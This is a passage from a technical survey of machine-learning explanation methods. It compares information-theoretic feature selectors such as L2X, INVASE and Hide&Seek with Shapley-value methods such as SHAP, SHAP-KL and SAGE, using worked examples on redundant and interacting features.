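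A fixed k is awkward when some predictions depend on more features than others. In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) use synthetic datasets in which the output's distribution depends on three features for half of the inputs and five for the other half. A selector must include two irrelevant features for the first half if k = 5, or leave out two relevant ones for the second half if k = 3.

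INVASE lets the size of the subset vary. Yoon (2019), in *INVASE*, trains a selector to minimise the average of

D(p(Y|x) ‖ p(Y|x_S)) + λ|S|

where D is the KL divergence and λ is a penalty for each selected feature. The first term looks different from L2X's objective, but expanding it shows that they are closely related:

D(p(Y|x) ‖ p(Y|x_S)) = Σ p(y|x) log2(1/p(y|x_S)) − Σ p(y|x) log2(1/p(y|x))

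The first sum is the expected log loss from L2X's theorem. The second is the entropy of the model's output at x, which doesn't depend on S. For a given number of features, the same subset therefore minimises both the KL divergence and the log loss. If we use one fixed subset for all inputs, the average KL divergence is I(X;Y) − I(X_S;Y), the information lost by hiding the other features. In the switch function, any fixed pair of features loses half of the one bit of information about the output.

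The KL form also shows that the goal is to reproduce the model's probabilities, including its uncertainty. Suppose the model gives a loan applicant a 60% chance of default. A subset that yields an estimate of 60% has a divergence of zero, while one that yields 90% has a divergence of 0.449 bits, even though it predicts default more strongly.

With the penalty, the selector should include a feature only if doing so reduces the loss by more than λ. At x = (0, 1, 0), the loss plus penalty is 1 bit with no features shown, 0.415 + λ with X2 shown, and 2λ with both X1 and X2 shown. The best choice is {1, 2} if λ is below 0.415, {2} if λ is between 0.415 and 0.585, and no features if λ is above 0.585. The same prediction by the same model can therefore have three different explanations, depending on λ.

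Jethani and colleagues describe the fixed k and the penalty as two forms of the same constrained problem. Both trade information against the number of features, but a fixed k gives every input the same number, while a penalty gives more features to the inputs where they reduce the loss most. The user still has to choose either k or λ, and λ is harder to interpret. People can decide to read ten words, but few have a view on how many bits of information each word should add.

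INVASE also trains its selector differently, using an actor-critic method from reinforcement learning that doesn't require a smooth version of the choice. The selector gives each feature its own probability of inclusion and decides on each one separately. A predictor network then predicts the output from the selected features, and a baseline network predicts it from all of them. The difference between their losses estimates the KL divergence, and the selector learns to assign higher probability to selections with a low sum of divergence and penalty. The baseline reduces noise in the training signal without changing which selection is best.

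A high penalty can stop the selector from learning anything. Early in training, the predictor has not learned to use any of the features, so dropping them reduces the penalty with almost no loss of accuracy. Once they are gone, the predictor cannot learn to use them. *Toward Causal-Aware RL* (Sun, 2022) adapts INVASE to control problems and tries two remedies: starting λ at zero and raising it gradually, and penalising deviations from a target share of features that falls during training from, say, half to none.

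Tuning a selector's penalty by prediction accuracy on held-out data, as is usual, can also mislead. When Ellinson and colleagues tested INVASE on synthetic data, accuracy was highest at penalties of 0.45 and 0.95, but the selected features matched the truly relevant ones better at 0.1.

### Blending features with noise

Hide&Seek, which Ellinson and colleagues presented in 2026, is the current form of the method. It keeps the penalty but replaces the all-or-nothing choice with a continuous mask. It has two small networks. The first, Hide, takes the input x and returns a number m_i between 0 and 1 for each feature. The second, Seek, predicts the output from a blended input:

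z_i = m_i x_i + (1 − m_i) r_i

Here r_i is a random draw of feature i from the training data. If a patient's temperature is 39 degrees, the random draw is 37 and the mask is 0.9, Seek receives 38.8. A mask of 1 leaves the temperature unchanged, and a mask of 0 replaces it with another patient's. Small changes in the mask produce small changes in the blended value and therefore in the loss, so ordinary gradient descent can train both networks at once. Because the random draws look like real values, unlike L2X's zeros, they make encoding harder.

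The loss is Seek's log loss plus λ times the average mask. Hide&Seek raises λ in proportion to the square of the elapsed time, so that the networks first learn to predict and then learn to do without features. With a linear increase instead, the share of relevant features found on synthetic data fell from 98% to 78%. After training, a feature counts as selected if its mask is above 0.5.

The information a mask lets through is far from linear in the mask's value. For a normally distributed feature and a fixed mask m, the blended value carries ½ log2(1 + m²/(1 − m)²) bits about the original one. That is 0.009 bits at a mask of 0.1, 0.5 bits at 0.5 and 3.2 bits at 0.9. These bits are about the feature's value, and most of them may be irrelevant to the output.

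Binary features are harder to hide in this way. With a mask of 0.1, a 1 becomes either 0.1 or 1, depending on the random draw, and a 0 becomes either 0 or 0.9. All four values are different, so a predictor given the mask could recover the original bit. A low mask is therefore weaker evidence that a feature is dispensable when the feature is binary than when it is continuous, as in most of Ellinson and colleagues' synthetic tests.

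Seek also receives no indication of which values are genuine. It learns the probability of the output given the blended input, which only approximates p(y|x_S). Ellinson and colleagues train on the labels in their datasets, so their selector explains the data. To explain an existing model, one would replace the labels with that model's outputs.

### Reading a selection

At x = (0, 1, 0), the selector picks {1, 2}. L2X scores this set as a whole. X1, the switch, is included only because X2 is too, since X1 alone would leave the full bit of uncertainty. L2X does not divide credit between the two features, and there is no total that their shares would have to add up to.

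The selected set doesn't show the direction of a feature's effect either. If L2X selects the word "boring" in a negative review, readers can guess which way it pushed the classifier, but only because they know English. In the switch function, {1, 2} doesn't indicate whether X2 = 1 made an output of 1 more or less likely. The absence of X3 is equally hard to interpret, since a feature may be missing because it is irrelevant, because it repeats what the selected ones reveal, or because k was too small.

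The answer also depends on k, and the best set for a larger k may not contain the best set for a smaller one. In the switch function, the best choice grows from {2} to {1, 2} to {1, 2, 3} as k increases, so the choices look like a ranking. This nesting fails for a model with three independent fair bits that outputs the exclusive-or of X1 and X2 with probability 0.8 and copies X3 otherwise. For the input (1, 0, 1), both rules give 1. If we can show only one feature, the best is X3, which raises the probability of 1 from 0.5 to 0.6, while X1 or X2 alone leaves it unchanged. If we can show two, the best pair is {1, 2}, which raises the probability to 0.9 and leaves out X3. Under a penalty, X3 alone is never the best choice, because whenever its gain exceeds its penalty, the pair has a larger net gain.

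Vo and colleagues found the same kind of instability in practice. L2X must be retrained for each k, and in one review of a dance show, the word "amazing" was among the top five words when k was 5, missing from the top ten when k was 10, and ninth when k was 20. Some of this may come from interactions between words, as in the example above, and some from differences between training runs. The classifier's prediction from the selected words alone matched its prediction from the whole review 83.4% of the time with five words, 84.8% with ten and 84.1% with twenty, so a larger k did not reliably improve the match.

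Selectors produce a number for each feature, which Chen and colleagues call an importance score. The switch function shows that these scores are sampling weights chosen to minimize expected loss, and should not be read as contributions. Suppose L2X has k = 2 and a predictor that gives the true probabilities. At x = (0, 1, 0), the loss is 0.415 bits if both draws select X2, 1 bit if both select X1, and zero if they select one each. If each draw selects X2 with probability p and X1 otherwise, the expected loss is 0.415p² + (1 − p)², which is lowest at p = 0.71. The ideal weights are therefore 0.29 for X1, 0.71 for X2 and 0 for X3.

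X2 gets the higher weight only because the same feature can be drawn twice. INVASE decides on each feature separately, so it can't draw one twice. With λ below 0.415, its ideal probabilities are 1, 1 and 0. Both methods return {1, 2}, but their weights differ from each other and from the Shapley values of 0.25, 0.375 and −0.125.

The same caution applies to masks. Ellinson and colleagues rank 100 genes in breast tumours by their average mask, and the gene ESR1 comes first with 0.999. This means Hide kept ESR1 almost intact in nearly every tumour, not that ESR1 supplied most of the information about the tumour's type.

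The selector's probabilities can perform poorly even as a ranking. Vo and colleagues' method, AIM, trains a selector alongside a second network that gives each word a weight for each class. On film reviews, the classifier made its original prediction 99.6% of the time when given the ten words with the highest class weights, but 80.2% of the time when given the ten with the highest selection probabilities. Vo and colleagues attribute the difference to AIM's selector treating each word independently, so the words it rates highest need not work well as a set.

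### One pass per prediction

A trained selector explains a prediction in a single pass, without running the original model. According to Chen and colleagues, Kernel SHAP and LIME need thousands of model evaluations for each input. Training L2X requires one model evaluation per training input, or 25,000 for the film reviews. At 2,000 evaluations per review, Kernel SHAP would reach that number after about a dozen reviews. L2X's two networks also take time to train, but in Chen and colleagues' synthetic tests, L2X explained 10,000 inputs much faster than Kernel SHAP, even with training time included.

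Training a selector would be wasted effort for someone who only needs to explain one rejected loan application. The selector also has to be retrained whenever the model changes and, in L2X, whenever the user wants a different k.

Selectors trained on mutual information are faster than SHAP methods that sample subsets for each input, but not faster than Shapley methods in general. Ellinson and colleagues timed how long several methods took to train on 10,000 synthetic inputs and explain 10,000 more. TreeSHAP took 2 seconds, including the time to train the tree model. L2X took 3 seconds and Hide&Seek took 5 seconds, while LIME took 11 minutes and INVASE took 79 minutes. Once trained, FastSHAP's network also needs only one pass to explain each prediction. The speed comes from training an explainer in advance or from using the model's structure, and both are possible with Shapley values.

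## Do the two differ in what they value or in how they combine subsets?

At x = (0, 1, 0) in the switch function, SHAP returns the scores 0.25, 0.375 and −0.125, while L2X returns the set {1, 2}. This difference between a game-theoretic and an information-theoretic method combines two separate choices, what v(S) measures and what to do with its values. In SHAP, v(S) is the probability of one class, and in L2X it is how well S reproduces the model's whole output distribution. SHAP then averages marginal contributions, while L2X looks for the best subset. Researchers have also averaged contributions to an information score and looked for the subset that gives one class the highest probability.

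### Three choices behind an explanation

Covert and colleagues describe each of their 26 methods by three choices: the removal rule, the model behaviour and the summary. The model behaviour is the quantity that v(S) tracks as features are removed, such as a class probability or a loss. The summary condenses the 2^d values of v into something a person can read. Any combination of the three choices defines a method. The researchers tested 80 combinations, 68 of them new, but all of them produced scores rather than selecting a subset.

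SHAP and L2X differ in all three choices, so an experiment that compares them can't show which choice is responsible for the result. If both use the conditional rule, which L2X's predictor approximates, two differences remain:

| What v(S) measures | Average of marginal contributions | Best subset |
|---|---|---|
| Score of one class | SHAP | Extremal Perturbations, MIR, FIDO-CA |
| Closeness to the whole output distribution | SHAP-KL, L-Shapley and C-Shapley (as defined) | L2X, INVASE |

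The three methods in the top right cell were designed for images. Extremal Perturbations looks for the region of a given size that gives a chosen class the highest score when the rest of the image is blurred. MIR (minimal image representation) looks for the smallest region that keeps the score above a threshold. FIDO-CA fills in the hidden region with a generative model and, like INVASE, penalizes each feature shown.

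The rows differ most clearly when there are more than two classes. Suppose a model classifies an image as 50% cat and 50% dog, and hiding the ears changes this to 50% cat, 25% dog and 25% fox. If v is the probability of "cat", the ears make no difference. The KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.5 bits, so a score based on the whole distribution counts the ears as informative.

With two classes, the probability of one determines the probability of the other, but the rows can still rank subsets differently. In the earlier loan example, the subset that yields 90% has the higher class score but the worse KL divergence.

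The columns don't separate game theory from information theory either. Covert and colleagues show that selecting features with a penalty λ amounts to offering every player the same wage λ and finding the group whose earnings exceed its total wages by the most. If the bakery from the earlier example offers each worker 100 a day, the baker alone brings in exactly her wage, while the two workers together bring in 40 more than their combined wages. The selector would therefore pick the pair, whereas the Shapley value divides the same earnings between them.

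### Shapley values in bits

Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, introduced SHAP-KL because they wanted scores that respect the model's uncertainty instead of favouring one class. Its value function is

v_x(S) = −D(p(Y|x) ‖ p(Y|x_S))

This is the KL divergence from INVASE's objective with the sign reversed, and SHAP-KL computes ordinary Shapley values for it. When feature i joins S, the value changes by

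Σ p(y|x) log2[ p(y|x_S∪{i}) / p(y|x_S) ]

with the sum running over the labels y. We can read this in terms of the sender and receiver from the discussion of L2X. If both already know x_S, it is the number of bits by which also knowing x_i shortens the average message about the model's output. It is negative if x_i makes the message longer.

L2X's expected log loss differs from this KL divergence only by an amount that doesn't depend on S, and that amount cancels out of every marginal contribution. SHAP-KL therefore averages contributions to the same score that L2X uses to choose the best subset. Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, proved that the two forms of the score give identical Shapley values. They also showed that these values sum to D(p(Y|x) ‖ p(Y)), the divergence between the prediction with all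 features known and the prediction with none.

In the switch function at x = (0, 1, 0), the model is certain that Y = 1, so v is the log loss from L2X's table with the sign reversed. It is −1 with no features, −0.415 with X2, −2 with X3 and 0 with the pair {1, 2}. If X3 comes first, it lowers v by 1 bit, because the probability of Y = 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If it comes after X2 but before the switch, X1, it lowers v by 0.585 bits, and once we know the switch it has no effect. Its score is 1/3 × (−1) + 1/6 × (−0.585) = −0.43 bits. The same calculation gives 0.57 bits for X1 and 0.86 bits for X2, and the three scores add up to 1 bit, the model's whole reduction in uncertainty.

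The ordinary SHAP values have the same signs and ranking as the SHAP-KL values, but their shares of the total are 50%, 75% and −25%, compared with 57%, 86% and −43% for SHAP-KL. Since the model is certain here, the logarithm accounts for the entire difference. A fall from 0.5 to 0.25 is as large as a rise from 0.5 to 0.75 in probability, but in bits the fall is 1 and the rise is only 0.585.

This change of scale would not affect a selector with a fixed k, because the subset with the highest probability also has the highest log probability. Shapley values depend on how much v changes at each step, not only on which subset has the highest v. The units of v therefore matter more when we average than when we select, unless the selector uses a penalty, which has to be in the same units as v.

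Jethani and colleagues estimate the scores by training a network to predict the output from randomly masked inputs, then fitting them with the same weighted regression as Kernel SHAP. A faster version, FastSHAP-KL, trains an explainer network as FastSHAP does.

### The authors of L2X tried both

Five years before SHAP-KL, the four researchers who developed L2X published *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018). The paper values a subset by the expected log probability of the model's output given x_S, which is L2X's expected log loss with the sign reversed. It then takes Shapley values of this score, whereas L2X looks for the best subset.

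The film review "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks." illustrates the need for averaging. The word "not" has almost no sentiment by itself, so its value alone is close to zero. It matters because of the words that follow it, and its Shapley value includes its contribution to subsets that contain those words.

To save computation on long reviews, L-Shapley uses only subsets of a word and its near neighbours, and C-Shapley uses only unbroken runs of words within the same neighbourhood. With one neighbour on each side, L-Shapley needs four model evaluations per word. An information-theoretic bound on the error shows that L-Shapley is close to the exact Shapley value on average if distant words add little information about a word once we know its neighbours, whether or not we also know the output. The bound for C-Shapley is slightly looser. Both bounds use a stricter measure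 of dependence than mutual information, in which positive and negative terms can't cancel.

This paper's experiments used a different score from the one in its main definition. For every method tested, Chen and colleagues scored subsets by the log probability of the predicted class and replaced hidden features with reference values, such as padding for words and average brightness for pixels. L-Shapley and C-Shapley as defined belong in the bottom row of the table, but the versions tested belong in the top row and use the fixed-value rule. Their good results on text and images are therefore evidence for the approximation, not for valuing subsets by information about the whole output.

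### Dividing the information in a dataset

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, used Shapley values to explain a model's performance over a whole dataset. Their method, SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), sets v(S) to the reduction in the model's average loss when it has the features in S instead of none. If the loss is log loss and the model gives the true probabilities, this reduction is the mutual information:

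v(S) = I(X_S; Y)

The equality requires an optimal model when Y is the label in a dataset. If Y is the model's own output, as in L2X, it holds for any model as long as we use the conditional rule.

Each marginal contribution is now a conditional mutual information, I(X_i; Y | X_S). For three features, the chain rule gives

I(X; Y) = I(X1; Y) + I(X2; Y | X1) + I(X3; Y | X1, X2)

and the same holds for any other order. The contributions in every order therefore add up to I(X; Y), and so do their averages, the Shapley values. In the switch function, the total is 1 bit:

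| Order of arrival | X1 adds | X2 adds | X3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.311 | 0.189 | 0.5 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.5 | 0.189 | 0.311 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.311 | 0.5 | 0.189 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.189 |
| Average | 0.27 | 0.365 | 0.365 |

The switch is credited with more than a quarter of the information, although it provides none on its own. No entry in the table is negative, because learning a feature can't increase the uncertainty about Y on average. X3, which lowered the probability of the output at (0, 1, 0), now has the same score as X2, since the switch selects each of them for half of the inputs.

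Covert and colleagues also show that SAGE values are averages of Shapley values computed separately for each input. For the switch function, the scores in bits at (0, 1, 0) are 0.57, 0.86 and −0.43. At (0, 1, 1), where X2 and X3 agree, they are −0.03, 0.76 and 0.26. The switch's score is slightly negative here because someone who knows only that X3 = 1 becomes less sure of the output after learning that X3 was not selected. The other six inputs repeat these two patterns with the roles of X2 and X3 or of 0 and 1 exchanged. The averages over all eight inputs are 0.27, 0.365 and 0.365, as in the table.

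Shapley values come out the same whether we average v over the inputs first or compute scores for each input and then average them. The order does matter when we choose the best subset, which is why L2X gets 1 bit from two features in the switch function and a fixed pair gets only 0.5. The formula I(X_S; Y) appears in both SAGE and L2X, but S is a fixed set in SAGE and depends on the input in L2X.

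In practice, SAGE scores differ from mutual information for two reasons. First, real models are not optimal, and a miscalibrated one can extract less information from a set of features than they contain. Second, the sampling algorithm draws hidden features from their marginal distribution. The SAGE paper acknowledges that this shifts the scores away from the information in the features and toward the model's mechanism.

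The players in the information game can also be things other than a model's inputs. In *Revisiting RAG Retrievers*, Zheng, Kalaev and colleagues (2026) apply the game to retrievers, the search tools that fetch documents for a language model before it answers a question. Each retriever scores passages of text, and Y is an estimate of how much each passage supports the correct answer. The Shapley values of I(X_S; Y) then divide the information about useful passages among the retrievers. Across thirteen retrievers, the researchers found that those based on graphs of connected concepts supplied largely the same information, while BM25, an older method that matches words, supplied information the others lacked.

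### Information about the answer, or less uncertainty?

Watson and colleagues wanted to explain how uncertain a model's predictions are, as well as the predictions themselves. In their example, an outcome Y has a normal distribution with mean X and standard deviation Z. SHAP explains the expected outcome, which is X, so X gets all the credit and Z gets none. But anyone who needs a range that contains Y, say, 95% of the time also needs to know Z.

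One proposed value function is v(S) = −H(Y|x_S), which rises as the features in S make the output less uncertain. It looks very similar to the score behind SHAP-KL, because both average the log probability log2 p(y|x_S) over the possible outputs. SHAP-KL weights the outputs by p(y|x), the model's probabilities given every feature, while the entropy score weights them by p(y|x_S), the probabilities given only the features in S.

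This small change affects what counts as a contribution. In the switch function at (0, 1, 0), learning only that X3 = 0 lowers the probability of the correct output from 1/2 to 1/4. Under SHAP-KL this is a loss of 1 bit, but under the entropy score it is a gain of 0.189 bits, because uncertainty falls even though the wrong output is now more likely. The Shapley values under the entropy score are 0.44, 0.53 and 0.03, so X3's value changes from large and negative to small and positive.

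Watson and colleagues show that the simpler method of running SHAP on the entropy of the model's full prediction explains a different quantity from H(Y|x_S). It averages the uncertainty that would remain if we knew all the features, whereas H(Y|x_S) also includes the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the hidden ones. For the switch function, the three inputs together leave no uncertainty about the prediction, so the entropy is always zero and every feature gets a score of zero.

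The next table shows the Shapley values and the best pair under each of these value functions. The first four rows are for the input (0, 1, 0), and the last is for the whole dataset.

| Value function | X1 | X2 | X3 | Best pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of Y = 1 (SHAP) | 0.25 | 0.375 | −0.125 | {1, 2} |
| −KL divergence (SHAP-KL) | 0.57 | 0.86 | −0.43 | {1, 2} |
| −Entropy given x_S | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.03 | {1, 2} |
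| −Average entropy of the full prediction | 0 | 0 | 0 | any |
| Mutual information over all inputs | 0.27 | 0.365 | 0.365 | any |

At this input, three of the four scores select the same pair, although the scores for X3 range from −0.43 to 0.03. Scores can select the same set even when v measures very different things in each.

The information scores have one theoretical advantage over the usual SHAP score. Watson and colleagues prove that, under both SHAP-KL and the entropy score, a feature adds nothing to a subset at every input if and only if the feature is independent of the output given that subset. When v is the expected outcome, a feature can add nothing to any subset and still carry information, as Z does in the example above. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) develops related games for predictions about several quantities and argues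 more generally that each value function is used to answer a different question.

### With the same value function

If SHAP-KL and L2X explain the same model with the same removal rule, and both estimate v correctly, they assign the same value to every subset. Both penalize a subset that gives a 90% chance of default when the full model predicts 60%, and both count a shift in probability from "fox" to "dog" even when the class being explained is "cat". Where SHAP and L2X differ on such points, the cause is SHAP's class score, not its averaging.

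But SHAP-KL still returns a score for each feature and L2X still returns a set, and the scores of the features in a set don't necessarily add up to the set's value. At (0, 1, 0), X1 and X2 have scores of 0.57 and 0.86, which add up to 1.43 bits, although showing the pair saves only 1 bit. The extra 0.43 offsets the negative score of X3. L2X leaves X3 out, so its output doesn't show that X3's score is negative.

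The features with the highest scores do not always form the best set. In the earlier example of a model that outputs the exclusive-or of X1 and X2 with probability 0.8 and copies X3 otherwise, SHAP-KL gives X1 and X2 0.39 bits each and X3 0.23 at the input (1, 0, 1), but the best single feature is X3. Jethani and colleagues point out that in cases like this no ranking can contain the best set of every size. For scores over whole datasets, Sarpong and Commey cite counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen showing that the Shapley axioms do not by themselves make the scores suitable for choosing a subset.

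The conflict disappears if each feature adds the same amount to every subset. A feature's Shapley value is then that amount, and the value of a set is the sum of its members' Shapley values plus a constant. The k features with the highest Shapley values therefore form the best set of size k, for any k. So when SHAP-KL and L2X share a value function, they can disagree about which features rank highest only if some feature's contribution depends on which others are already known.

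## What happens when features overlap or are informative only together?

Let v(S) = I(X_S; Y), the information that a set of features S carries about the model's output. With this value function, the Shapley values are those SAGE would compute for an ideal model, and selection means finding the set of k features with the highest v. Knowing the other features reduces what each one adds if they overlap, and increases it if they are informative only together. Either effect can make the k features with the highest Shapley values differ from the set of k features with the highest v.

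### Copies of the same feature

Suppose a model outputs Y = (A, B), where A is one of eight equally likely regions (3 bits) and B is the result of a fair coin toss (1 bit). The dataset has one column for B and m identical columns for A. If we add the columns one at a time, in any order, the first copy of A adds 3 bits of information about Y and the later copies add nothing. Each copy comes before the other copies in 1/m of the possible orders, so its Shapley value is 3/m bits. B adds 1 bit in every order, so its Shapley value is 1 bit.

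| Copies of A | Shapley value of each copy | Shapley value of B | Bits in the top feature | Bits in the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The best single feature is always a copy of A, which provides 3 bits, and the best pair is always B plus one copy of A, which together provide 4 bits. With two copies of A, the copies have the two highest Shapley values, even though the second adds no information to the first. With four copies, B has the highest Shapley value, although any copy of A provides three times as much information.

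These figures hold for each input, not just on average, because learning A always provides 3 bits of information and learning B always provides 1, whatever their values. SHAP-KL would therefore give each feature the same score for every prediction, and an ideal L2X selector with k = 2 would always pick B and one copy of A.

With two copies, the symmetry axiom is enough to cause the problem. A method that gives identical features identical scores must rank both copies above B, rank both below it, or give all three the same score, so it can never put exactly one copy and B on top. In *Shapley values for feature selection*, Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021) also trace the problem to the axioms. L2X and INVASE satisfy only a weaker form of symmetry, described by Covert and colleagues. Under this form, if a best set contains one of two equivalent features, swapping it for the other gives another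 best set.

Copying a feature can also change the scores of other features. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (Catav, Ernst and colleagues, 2020) considers three fair yes-or-no features and an outcome that is "yes" if f1 is "yes" and at least one of f2 and f3 is too. The Shapley values are 0.65 bits for f1 and 0.15 each for f2 and f3. After we add three copies of f1, each of the four identical features gets 0.15 while f2 and f3 rise to 0.18, so the most informative feature now ranks last. The combined score of the four also falls, to 0.59, because one of them is nearly always added early, and f2 and f3 then get more of the credit for the information the features provide in combination.

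Catav and colleagues describe a problem for a scientist who suspects that a certain biological mechanism causes a disease and therefore measures many proteins that the mechanism triggers. The more of these proteins the scientist measures, the less important each one looks.

### Paying two bakers or hiring one

There is still a good case for sharing credit among copies. Suppose the bakery from the earlier example has two equally good bakers but only enough work for one. Splitting one baker's pay between them is fair, since neither has a better claim to it, but someone deciding whom to hire should take only one. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (You, 2026) finds the same gap when the players are whole models. A model whose behaviour is an exact mixture of other models' behaviour can still have a positive Shapley value, even though removing it would lose nothing.

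Sharing credit also shows that both copies are informative, which a selection leaves out. Li, Bouma and Dhali (2026) confirmed in *When Does Synergy Help Active Feature Acquisition?* that two blood tests of kidney function, urea nitrogen and creatinine, carry redundant information about the outcomes of intensive-care patients. If a selector shows only creatinine, a doctor might conclude that urea nitrogen is uninformative, even though a different training run might have shown only urea nitrogen.

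Small differences between features can greatly change which ones are selected. Suppose the second copy of A is slightly damaged, so that it carries 2.9 of the 3 bits and nothing that the first copy lacks. The Shapley values barely change, from 1.5 each to 1.55 for the intact copy and 1.45 for the damaged one. But the best pair now always includes the intact copy and excludes the damaged one. With a finite sample, a selector may not reliably identify the better copy.

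Trained models themselves can treat duplicate features in either way. According to *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022), a random forest may use two duplicates equally often and so divide the importance between them, while the lasso, a form of linear regression that sets some coefficients to zero, may give it all to one.

If we know which features are copies, we can avoid the choice by treating them as one feature. A then gets 3 bits and B gets 1, and the ranking matches the best sets of both sizes. This is harder when features overlap only partly, as two related blood tests do, because it isn't obvious how much overlap should make them count as one.

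A selector also makes arbitrary choices when k is too large. In the example with two copies, one copy and B already carry all 4 bits. If k = 3, the third feature could equally well be the second copy or a column of random numbers. Covert and colleagues show that for any useless feature, some best set leaves it out, but other best sets may include it. Shapley values give a useless feature exactly zero. A penalty on each feature, as in INVASE, removes both the useless feature and the second copy.

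### Exclusive-or with a noisy copy of the answer

Let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits, and let Y be their exclusive-or. A third feature, X3, equals Y with probability 0.9. X3 alone carries 0.53 bits of information about Y, even if the model doesn't use it, because mutual information measures only how informative a feature is about Y.

| Features known | Information about Y (bits) |
|---|---|
| {1} or {2} | 0 |
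| {3} | 0.53 |
| {1, 2} | 1 |
| {1, 3} or {2, 3} | 0.53 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 |

X3 adds 0.53 bits to every set except {1, 2}, to which it adds nothing. Its Shapley value is (1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6) × 0.53 = 0.35. X1 adds 1 bit to {2} and 0.47 to {2, 3}, and nothing to the other sets, so its Shapley value is 1/6 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.47 = 0.32. X2 has the same value.

The top two features by Shapley value are therefore X3 and either X1 or X2, a pair that carries 0.53 bits. The best pair, X1 and X2, carries the full bit. X3 ranks first even though it is the only feature we could drop without losing information.

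The margin is small. X3 ranks first only if it carries more than half a bit of information about Y, which means agreeing with Y at least about 89% of the time. At 85% agreement, X3 has a Shapley value of 0.26 and X1 and X2 have 0.37 each, so the top two are the right pair. The gap is larger for single predictions. On the 90% of inputs where X3 agrees with Y, SHAP-KL gives 0.57 to X3 and 0.22 each to X1 and X2, while an ideal selector with k = 2 still picks {1, 2}.

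If we remove X3, Shapley values have the advantage. They give X1 and X2 half a bit each, which correctly identifies both as informative. A selector with k = 1 can't distinguish X1 from random noise, because any single feature leaves a full bit of uncertainty. With k = 2, {1, 2} is the best choice, but the selector still has to find it. If there are ten features and the selector starts with equal weights, two independent draws pick this pair only 2% of the time. INVASE has a similar difficulty. Selecting the pair improves its objective if λ is below 0.5, but adding only one of the two features incurs a penalty of λ and provides no information.

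X1 is useless without X2, and its Shapley value rises from 0 to 0.5 when X2 is added to the dataset. *The Berkelmans-Pries Feature Importance Method* (2023) proves that adding a feature can raise or lower the scores of the others under its own measure, which, like the Shapley value, averages over subsets of features.

Li and colleagues studied this obstacle in active feature acquisition, where a program chooses which measurement to take next for each case, such as a laboratory test for a patient. A program that scores measurements one at a time would never choose either input of an exclusive-or. Their method, SynAFA, also scores pairs. If a pair scores highest, SynAFA takes one of its two measurements and then chooses again.

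They tested SynAFA on synthetic data with a pair of features that together took 6 units of budget to acquire. With a budget of 8, its average lead in accuracy over three other methods rose from 0.7 to 7.7 percentage points as the pair changed from contributing separately to pure exclusive-or. Without the pair scores, it trailed by 4.3 points. With budgets of 3 or 5, SynAFA trailed the others by 5 to 6 points on pure exclusive-or, because it tried to acquire a pair that exceeded the budget. Blocking such pairs restored its lead. Scoring pairs therefore helps only if the budget covers both features, just as a selector needs k to be at least 2.

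### No ranking is right for every k

In the example with X3, that feature is the best on its own but is not in the best pair, so again no ranking can put both the best single feature and the best pair at the top. For this reason, Jethani and colleagues warn against calling the highest-scoring features the "most predictive".

Any ranking is therefore a compromise between different values of k. The Shapley ranking gives 0.53 bits with one feature, 0.53 with two and 1 with three, an average of 0.69. Ranking X3 last gives 0, 1 and 1, an average of 0.67. If we don't know how many features someone will read, the Shapley ranking is slightly better, even though it gives less information at k = 2.

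Exclusive-or is an extreme case, but the same thing can happen in an ordinary linear model. *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* (Ma and Tourani, 2020) describes a target that is the sum of three independent quantities plus noise. A fourth feature, S, is another sum of the same three quantities with its own noise. For example, the three quantities could be skills, and the target and S could be results on two exams that each test all three. The value function is the share of the target's variance that a linear regression explains.

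S alone explains 56%, while each skill alone explains 25%. The best pair is S and any one skill, which explains 58%. The best set of three is the three skills without S, which explains 75%. Adding S to them doesn't help, because its noise is unrelated to the noise in the target. The Shapley values are 0.26 for S and 0.16 for each skill, so the top three features by Shapley value are S and two skills, which explain only 62.5%.

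There is no general limit on how irregular these patterns can be. Cover and Van Campenhout (1977), in *On the Possible Orderings in the Measurement Selection Problem*, proved that for any ordering of the feature subsets in which no set is worse than a smaller set it contains, some problem with normally distributed data has error rates in exactly that order. Peña and Nilsson, in *On the Complexity of Discrete Feature Selection for Optimal Classification*, proved a similar result for features with any finite number of possible values. So no method can guarantee finding the best k features without checking every set of that size. Both results are about the probability of error, not mutual information, but they apply to selectors that choose features for accuracy. L2X trains a network instead of searching through the sets, so it can't guarantee finding the best one.

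### The smallest sufficient set

Finding the smallest set that predicts as well as all the features can be much easier than finding the best set of a given size. Peña and Nilsson show that it is enough to test each feature once, by removing it alone from the full set and keeping it only if the error rate rises. This works if every combination of feature values can occur and no two labels ever tie for most likely.

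Exact copies violate the first of these conditions. Removing either copy of A leaves the error rate the same because the other copy remains, so the check would discard both. There are two smallest sets, each containing B and one copy of A.

A Markov boundary is the smallest set of features that gives the target the same probabilities as the full set. It may be larger than the smallest set that preserves accuracy. In an example from Peña and Nilsson, a feature changes the probability of a label from 0 to 1/3. The most likely label is the same either way, so dropping the feature doesn't affect accuracy. But the feature still carries information, and it belongs to the Markov boundary.

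A feature outside the Markov boundary can have a higher Shapley value than all the features inside it combined. Ma and Tourani construct a target that depends, with some noise, on whether two yes-or-no features match. These two features form the Markov boundary. A third feature influences the target only through them, so it adds nothing once we know them. With accuracy as the value function, the first two features have Shapley values of 0.09 each, and the third has 0.22. Ma and Tourani describe these as possibility results and leave open how common such cases are in real data.

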